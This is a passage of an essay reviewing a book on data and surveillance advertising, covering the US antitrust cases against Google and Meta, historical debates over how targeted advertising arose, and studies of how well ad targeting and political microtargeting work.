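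Wiggins puts more weight on norms. If people insist that information must always be free, he said, "we are consenting to surveillance capitalism". The New York Times introduced its paywall in 2011, when many clever people thought the idea ridiculous. Wiggins listed donations and state support as other ways to pay for news. The book's closing argument is that surveillance advertising is unnecessary, and Jones said the same on the podcast, citing the Times and the newsletter service Substack. Their host replied that she already paid for too many subscriptions.

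Her complaint identifies a real limit. A newspaper can survive on the minority of readers who pay, but a search engine that charged everyone would lose most of its users. Early Google is a better example for Jones and Wiggins than the Times, since it earned billions from advertisements without using personal profiles and kept search free. In his review for The Nation, Tarnoff finds the proposed remedies too modest.

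### The Google search case

When the book appeared in March 2023, none of the large American antitrust cases against Google and Meta had reached a verdict. Judges have since decided three of them, so antitrust is the easiest of the remedies to test.

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear with search results. Google handled about 90% of American searches. In 2021 it paid phone makers, mobile carriers and browser developers $26.3 billion, mostly to make its search engine the default. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) explains that the court treated the contracts as exclusive in practice, even where their terms did not require exclusivity. The contracts denied rivals the scale they needed to improve.

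Mehta's findings on data come close to the book's argument. According to a case summary on the legal site JD Supra, the court found that a larger search engine obtains more user data, which improves its results and attracts more users. More users attract advertisers, whose money helps the company grow further. Mehta noted that Microsoft's Bing would need more than seventeen years to collect the user data that Google gathered in thirteen months. However, this data records what people in general search for and click on, so it gives Google power over search whether or not Google keeps an advertising profile of each person. A law against such profiles would leave this advantage largely intact.

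Mehta ruled on remedies in September 2025. He refused the government's request to make Google sell Chrome, the browser through which about 20% of American searches pass. He found that lawful conduct, including better search and steady innovation, had played an important part in maintaining Google's monopoly. He banned exclusive contracts but allowed Google to go on paying for default placement in agreements of up to a year. For six years, Google must also give qualified rivals parts of its index of web pages and data on users' clicks and queries, which the court called "the bread and butter of Google's scale advantage". MediaPost's *Google AI Created Unknowns In Judge's Search Remedies* notes that the order leaves out advertising data.

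Generative AI influenced the decision. In a passage quoted in Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case*, Mehta wrote that established companies and start-ups had "hundreds of billions of dollars in capital" to build products that threatened traditional search. He saw this money as a reason to expect competition, while Jones had named the same kind of finance as a condition for building ChatGPT. Both can be right, since the money may produce a few very large new rivals to Google.

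As the book's framework helps to show, data sharing intended to limit corporate power can also spread records of people's behaviour to more companies. The court therefore required security standards and audits for the companies that receive them. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* criticises the order for leaving the default payments, the conduct at the centre of the case, largely in place.

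Mehta settled the details of the judgment in December 2025, and both sides appealed. Google argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The federal government asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding and to stop Google from sharing its revenue with Apple and others. State enforcers want a ban on payments for default status. Without one, they say, Google could "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

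### The Google advertising technology case

The second case concerned software used to sell advertising space on other companies' websites. A publisher uses an ad server to manage its space, and an exchange runs an auction for each advertisement while the page loads. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google held illegal monopolies in both kinds of software and had unlawfully tied the two. Publishers who wanted full access to the advertisers using Google's buying tools had to use both its exchange and its ad server. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech Business*, adds that Google used auction rules to favour its own business and overcharged publishers.

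Much of this system came from Google's purchase of DoubleClick. Brinkema accepted that the purchase had helped Google gain its power but did not find it anticompetitive in itself. She based her ruling mainly on Google's control of the tools and the auctions. The ruling is strong evidence of corporate power over the market for web advertising, but weaker evidence that this power came from personal data.

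In September 2026 Brinkema declined to make Google sell either business. Google must instead let rival exchanges work with its ad server on the same terms as its own exchange and share auction data with them in real time. The government had asked for the order to last fifteen years, but it lasts six. According to Montoya, who wanted a breakup, Brinkema thought a sale would be too complex and also considered that AI might disrupt this kind of advertising. Constantin (2026) reports in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* that the European Commission examined the same conduct and concluded that only a sale of part of Google's services would fix it. The Justice Department welcomed the order in September but left open an appeal, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

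### The Meta case

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Meta to undo its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, accusing it of monopolising "personal social networking", meaning services for keeping up with friends and family. Meta won in November 2025, when Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had not proved that Meta held a monopoly at that time. He counted TikTok and YouTube as competitors, partly because users moved between them and Meta's apps when one of the services went down.

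Meta's defence on appeal relies on how much its products have changed. In MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026), the company says that friends' posts now make up less than 15% of Facebook's news feed and 5% of Instagram's. Ranking software fills most of the rest. The optimisation for engagement that Wiggins and Jones criticise has therefore helped Meta to argue that it faces more competition, because a feed of strangers' videos competes with similar feeds on other services. MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that the FTC pressed the appeals court to reinstate its case in October 2026.

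Boasberg's ruling was about competition for users' time, but a company can face strong competition for time and still hold detailed records on billions of people. In a separate lawsuit that deals more directly with data, Facebook's users allege that a monopoly let the company take their personal data without paying for it. MediaPost's *Meta Users Press Appeals Court To Reinstate Monopoly Claims* (2026) reports that in June they were asking an appeals court to revive the claim.

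## Was it a choice, and does targeting work?

Every remedy that Jones and Wiggins consider assumes that people could organise the data business differently. Historians and critics of data companies disagree about how much choice anyone had. They also disagree about whether personal data makes advertising work, which affects how much anyone would lose by giving up that data.

### Zuboff on Google's discovery

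In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff gives Google the leading role. Digital systems produce far more data than they need to run, and Google had kept its users' search histories without much thought, as research material. In late 2000, as the dot-com crash made investment scarce, the company began using those histories to predict which advertisements people would click. Zuboff calls the spare data "behavioural surplus". According to *Capitalism without Surveillance?*, Breckenridge's review of the book, Zuboff compares Google's use of this data to the enclosure of common land, because the company took a resource before any law established who owned it.

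Zuboff's account explains well why legislators acted so late, since few people outside Google knew the resource existed. It also explains why carmakers, refrigerator makers and insurers have tried to copy the method. One engineer told her that a company that learns to extract value from data keeps going "unless somebody makes you stop". She also notes that the founders of Google and Facebook designed their companies' shares so that outside investors had little say. If shareholders could not outvote the founders, the founders had more freedom than an explanation based on investor pressure implies.

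The dates are a problem for Zuboff, since Google did not sell advertising based on personal profiles until 2009. Part of the conflict is over definitions, because she counts any use of behavioural records to predict clicks, while the historian Matthew Crain counts files on individuals. Google's scientists did apply in 2003 for a patent on building user profiles for advertising, but the application shows only that the company had the idea. Google may have found a new way to profit from watching people, but it was not the first company to do so. DoubleClick was already following people from site to site in the 1990s, before Google sold any advertisements. Breckenridge objects that Zuboff ignores firms such as Equifax and Experian, and points out that American credit agencies were collecting records of people's conduct in the nineteenth century.

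### Crain on policy, marketers and investors

In *Profit over Privacy* (2021), Crain spreads the responsibility among marketers, start-ups, investors and politicians. Marketers had a pressing reason to want data. In 1965 three television commercials could reach 80% of American women aged 18 to 49, but a few decades later it took nearly a hundred. Interactive media threatened to make audiences even harder to reach by letting people avoid advertising altogether.

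Marketers therefore lobbied the Clinton administration, starting before the technology for successful online campaigns existed, as Ferrari Braun (2022) notes in *Book Review*, an assessment of Crain's history. The administration decided that private companies would lead the internet's development with government help. Investors then funded advertising networks such as DoubleClick and many of the start-ups that bought advertisements from them. The start-ups' spending made the networks look like a good investment, which brought in more money. In the same years, privacy groups asked Congress to make companies get people's consent before collecting their data. Trade associations defeated them, and the government settled on "notice and choice", under which companies disclose what they collect and people who object can go elsewhere. In *The Privacy Imperative*, an interview with Hendrix (2022),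 Crain said the 1990s had plenty of competition, but it was "about who could surveil us the best".

Several events suggest that Congress could have decided otherwise. In May 2000 a majority of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) recommended a law on online privacy, but the commission's next chairman declined to pursue it in October 2001. Nathalie Maréchal, a policy researcher who joined Crain in the interview, blamed the attacks of 11 September for turning Washington from protecting privacy towards collecting as much data as possible. Congress had already passed a law in 1998 to protect the data of children under 13. Crain told Hendrix that it exists only because a small group of activists began working on the subject in 1995. In December 2007 the FTC voted four to one to let Google buy DoubleClick without conditions. The dissenting commissioner, Pamela Jones Harbour, warned that this left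 both competition and privacy inadequately protected.

Crain also shows that once some companies were selling advertising based on profiles, others found it hard to abstain. By the end of the 2000s, Google, Facebook, Microsoft, AOL and Yahoo were all selling it. He thinks early laws could have limited the practice in several ways, but that changing course became harder as the practice gained money and momentum. He therefore agrees with Jones and Wiggins about the 1990s, but on the years that followed he is closer than they are to critics who stress the force of markets.

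### Tarnoff's charge of voluntarism

Tarnoff accepts that people made choices, but calls this "only half the truth". People choose under constraints, and he thinks the book says too little about how capitalism and empire set those constraints. He warns of a slide into voluntarism, which treats history as the result of what people willed. He worries that readers who think the past was freely chosen may underestimate what it would take to change the future.

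Crain's five companies are the best evidence for this view. They had different founders, products and cultures, yet within a few years they were all selling the same kind of advertising. If Google's founders had refused to sell it, advertisers could have gone to Yahoo or Microsoft. If this view is right, changing one company's conduct or the character of its managers would achieve little.

Tarnoff finds Jones and Wiggins's proposals too modest because they adjust the balance of power but leave the basic social order in place. He wants a politics that builds new structures, and he sees its beginnings in community-run broadband networks and in gig workers who organise despite the apps that keep them apart. These examples show that people can own and run some of the infrastructure themselves, though none of them yet pays for a search engine or a social network.

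Jones and Wiggins gave their interviews on these matters before Tarnoff's review, so this reply to it is a reconstruction. Jones accepts that structures limit choices. The conditions he named for ChatGPT, such as privacy law and corporate finance, were structures, and he told Hendrix that careful use of data has to recognise the limits set by "regulation, power, politics". But he argues that people made the structures too. On Future Hindsight he gave the example of the car, which a society can adopt without driving a highway through the Bronx and destroying the communities there.

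The book also tells a story about how little good intentions can achieve, which is hardly a voluntarist moral. In the 1890s Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the Prudential insurance company, argued that high death rates among Black Americans proved they were biologically inferior, and insurers used such claims to refuse them cover. The sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois exposed the faults in Hoffman's data and reasoning, but the discrimination continued. Wiggins and Jones conclude that "it isn't enough to be right" without power or publicity.

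This reply answers the charge that Jones and Wiggins think history is frictionless, but it does less to answer the complaint about remedies. If American corporate law makes it plausible to spend billions before earning anything, as Jones says, then a proportionate remedy would include changing that law. Their main proposals, on antitrust, platform liability and pressure from employees, do not include such a change.

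### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The rival accounts make different predictions about countries with similar markets but different laws. If law was decisive, surveillance advertising should be weaker where privacy law has long bound companies. If the pressures of capitalism were decisive, it should look much the same everywhere. If Google's discovery was decisive, the practice should have spread from Google after 2000, but the earlier history of DoubleClick already contradicts this.

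The evidence from Europe is mixed. The European Union has had data protection rules for companies since 1995, yet Google and Facebook built the same business there as in America. This supports Tarnoff, unless it happened because regulators rarely enforced the rules. Enforcement has since had some effect. In January 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €390 million for using people's data for personalised advertising without a valid legal basis, and that November Meta began to offer Europeans a paid version without advertisements, though most users still see advertisements.

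This comparison is limited because the companies were American, so Europe never had a separate industry to observe. Countries that developed their own services make a better test. Ferrari Braun points to Minitel, a French network of home terminals that its creators conceived as a public good and that peaked in the mid-1990s. People paid for many of its services by the minute through their telephone bills, and the telephone company passed a share to whoever ran the service. Millions of people used this commercial online system, which did not depend on advertisers.

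Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat in China, offers an even sharper contrast. Advertising supplied only about 17% of its revenue in 2023, and most of the rest came from games, other digital goods and payments. Yet Tencent grew up with venture capital, a huge free social network and, until 2021, no comprehensive privacy law, so a reader of Chapter 12 would expect it to have become another Facebook. Tencent is not a model of privacy, since it gathers a great deal of data and works under close state control. But it shows that a company can combine growth capital, weak privacy law and an enormous audience without making advertising its main business. This supports the view that the American result was contingent, and it also suggests that the causes Jones and Wiggins list were not enough by themselves to produce it.

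### Hwang's case that much online advertising fails

Critics such as Zuboff fear surveillance advertising because they think it works. Tim Hwang, a former Google policy official, argues in *Subprime Attention Crisis* (2020) that much of it does not. He compares the market with the mortgage securities that failed in 2008, because buyers pay for what they cannot properly inspect. He gave two examples in *Adtech and the Attention Economy*, a 2020 conversation with Weigel. Procter & Gamble cut about $200 million from its digital advertising and saw no noticeable change in consumer behavior. Google itself reported that nearly 60% of advertisements never had a chance to be seen, for instance because they were too far down the page.

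Fraud adds to the waste, as when software imitates people and clicks on advertisements. Hwang thinks digital advertising may be just as bad as older kinds, though he does not claim it is worse. Like Wiggins, he sees the talk of data partly as salesmanship. Companies defend the loss of privacy by saying that people give their data in exchange for free services, but Hwang concludes that if advertising works as well without the data, the public gets nothing extra in return.

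His examples are weaker than controlled experiments. Procter & Gamble put money into other media at the same time, which may have made up for the cut. An essay in the London Review of Books, based on a year of conversations with people in the industry, finds his case plausible for display advertisements on websites but not for well-designed search campaigns, which practitioners say remain reasonably profitable.

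### The industry's defence

Advertising companies reply that targeting pays for services that everyone can use, including people who could not afford a subscription, and that it helps small firms most. Unlike a national brand, a craft brewery cannot afford television advertisements that most viewers will ignore, but it can pay to reach a few thousand likely customers and test different advertisements cheaply. One founder told the London Review of Books that a start-up could now get its product "in front of a global niche audience". Facebook used this argument in a full-page newspaper advertisement in December 2020, which accused Apple of harming small businesses by restricting tracking.

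This defence is obviously self-interested, but researchers can test it. They need to find out how many sales an advertisement causes, how much of that effect depends on personal data, and who receives the extra money.

### The eBay experiments

The best-known test of whether online advertising causes sales took place at eBay in 2012. Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis, then economists at the company, described it in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2015). eBay had been paying search engines to show its advertisement to people who typed "eBay". When it stopped paying Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine for this, clicks on the free search results replaced 99.5% of the lost advertisement clicks.

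The economists then stopped all of eBay's search advertising on Google in about 30% of American market areas, chosen at random, and compared sales there with sales elsewhere. A conventional analysis, which credits advertising with the purchases that accompany it, had estimated the return at above 1,600%. The estimate from the experiment was minus 63%, so each dollar spent brought back about 37 cents. The advertisements won some new and occasional customers, but most of the money was spent advertising to regular customers who would have bought anyway.

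This is strong evidence that advertisers can badly overrate what they buy. We can learn little from it about personal data, because eBay was choosing advertisements by search terms. eBay was also already famous, and an unknown shop would not have got its clicks back without paying for advertisements. Few companies seem eager to run the same test. According to the London Review of Books, Justin Rao and Andrey Simonov searched a large set of advertising records for signs of similar experiments and found none. They suggested that managers did not want to learn that their past spending had been wasted.

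### What publishers lose without cookies

Cookies let advertisers recognise a browser on many sites. In 2019 Google researchers Deepak Ravichandran and Nitish Korula disabled such cookies for randomly chosen visitors to 500 large publishers' sites. Revenue from those visitors fell by 52% on average. That year Veronica Marotta, Vibhanshu Abhishek and Alessandro Acquisti studied millions of sales of advertising space by one American media company. They estimated that a cookie raised the publisher's revenue by only about 4%, or $0.00008 per advertisement.

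The 52% and 4% figures differ partly because the studies used different sites and methods. Google ran a randomised experiment, while the other researchers had to adjust statistically for differences between visitors with and without cookies. But Google's figure also exaggerates what publishers would lose if everyone's cookies disappeared. Suppose advertisers have $100 to spend on 100 page views, and half of the visitors lose their cookies. If advertisers then spend $65 on the visitors they can still recognise and $35 on the others, the experiment would show a 46% loss on page views without cookies. If all the visitors lost their cookies and advertisers still spent $100, publishers would lose nothing. Some advertisers would probably spend less, so the true loss lies between zero and the experiment's figure.

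A more recent test also points to a substantial loss. In 2024 Google removed these cookies for 1% of users of its Chrome browser and tried out replacement tools intended to protect privacy. Zhengrong Gu, Garrett Johnson and Shunto Kobayashi found in *Can Privacy Technologies Replace Cookies?* (2025) that publishers' revenue from the affected users fell by roughly 30%, and that the new tools recovered little of that loss. Advertisers could still shift their spending to the other 99% of users, so this test too may overstate the effect of a general ban. Google decided in 2025 to keep the cookies.

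### What advertisers lose on Meta

In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (2022), Nils Wernerfelt and three colleagues describe the largest experiment on the value of data to advertisers, which they ran with more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. Meta normally learns from other companies' sites and apps who bought something, and shows advertisements to people who seem likely to do the same. For a random group of users, the researchers had Meta aim for clicks instead, which it can observe without outside data. Another group saw no advertisements from the campaign, so the researchers could count only the customers gained through advertising.

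The median cost of gaining a customer was $43.88 with outside data and $60.19 without it, an increase of 37%. A seller who makes $50 from each new customer would profit at the first cost and lose money at the second. Losing the data appeared to hurt small advertisers more than large ones, as the industry says.

Some of the researchers had worked for Meta, but the experiment is well designed and is the best evidence against the claim that personal data adds nothing. An important limit is that Meta kept everything it knew from people's behaviour on its own apps, so the experiment measured the value of adding outside records to an already detailed file. It did not test how well Meta would do with no personal data at all. Whether a saving of about $16 per customer justifies the tracking is also a political judgement that the result does not settle.

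### Political microtargeting

Elections are a harder test of persuasion, because most voters already have firm opinions. Research supports Wiggins and Jones's caution about the effects of political manipulation. *Data campaigning* (Baldwin-Philippi, 2019) describes the research as more mixed than journalists and campaign staff suggest. The political scientist Eitan Hersh told the Senate in 2018 that nobody had produced public evidence that Cambridge Analytica's profiling worked.

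In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), Ben Tappin and colleagues measured how much more persuasive targeting could make political advertisements. They first tested a range of advertisements about two American policy proposals, on immigration and a basic income, to learn which kinds of people each one persuaded. In a new survey experiment, some people saw the advertisement that a model based on those results predicted would work best on them. Others saw either the best advertisement overall or one chosen at random. Targeting beat the alternatives by an average of 70% or more. If an ordinary advertisement changed the minds of 3 people in 100, one that was 70% more persuasive would change about 5.

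The advantage appeared mainly on one of the two issues, and targeting by more than one characteristic added no detectable benefit. A campaign might therefore get most of the benefit from a single fact about each voter, such as party or age, which it could learn without tracking anyone online. Researchers also paid the participants to watch, and voters scrolling through a feed may be less attentive.

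Software that writes a new message for each person has not yet made targeting much more effective. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 personal details about some of their 8,587 participants. Its tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 percentage points and its generic ones by 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. In a 2025 study of nearly 77,000 people who talked with chatbots, Hackenburg and other colleagues found that personalisation added less than one point on average. The chatbots could be persuasive, but this depended much more on how developers had trained and instructed them than on personalisation.

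### Power without strong persuasion

The advertising business can concentrate power even when its ads persuade few people, because advertisers compare platforms with one another. If $1,000 brings in ten customers through one platform and nine through another, an advertiser who trusts those figures has reason to spend the whole budget on the first, even if both results are poor. Advertisers who doubt the figures may not find better ones, since large platforms also supply much of the measurement. Hwang recalled that Facebook once overstated how long people watched its videos by 60 to 80%, and said that advertisers could not force it to be more open.

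The money spent on online advertising has effects even if the advertisements don't control people's minds. Crain reports that Google and Facebook took about 70% of American spending on online advertising, while the number of newsroom jobs at newspapers halved between 2006 and 2018. Newspapers had other troubles, including the loss of classified advertising, but they were also competing for the online advertising money that remained. Google also became the largest corporate lobbyist in the country.

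Privacy rules can strengthen the largest companies too. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg examined more than 27,000 websites before and after the General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018. They found that sites at first cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15%, but the market among those suppliers became 17% more concentrated because sites tended to drop small suppliers and keep Google and Facebook. Most of the change had faded by the end of 2018.

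A list of people can be useful to an advertiser who persuades very few of them. Crain describes how the British army advertised on Facebook to sixteen-year-olds around the time they received their exam results, suggesting a military career to those who were disappointed. In 2015 American anti-abortion groups used location data to send advertisements to women who had visited reproductive health clinics, for up to thirty days afterwards. Even if the groups changed nobody's mind, they had still bought access to women because of a medical visit.
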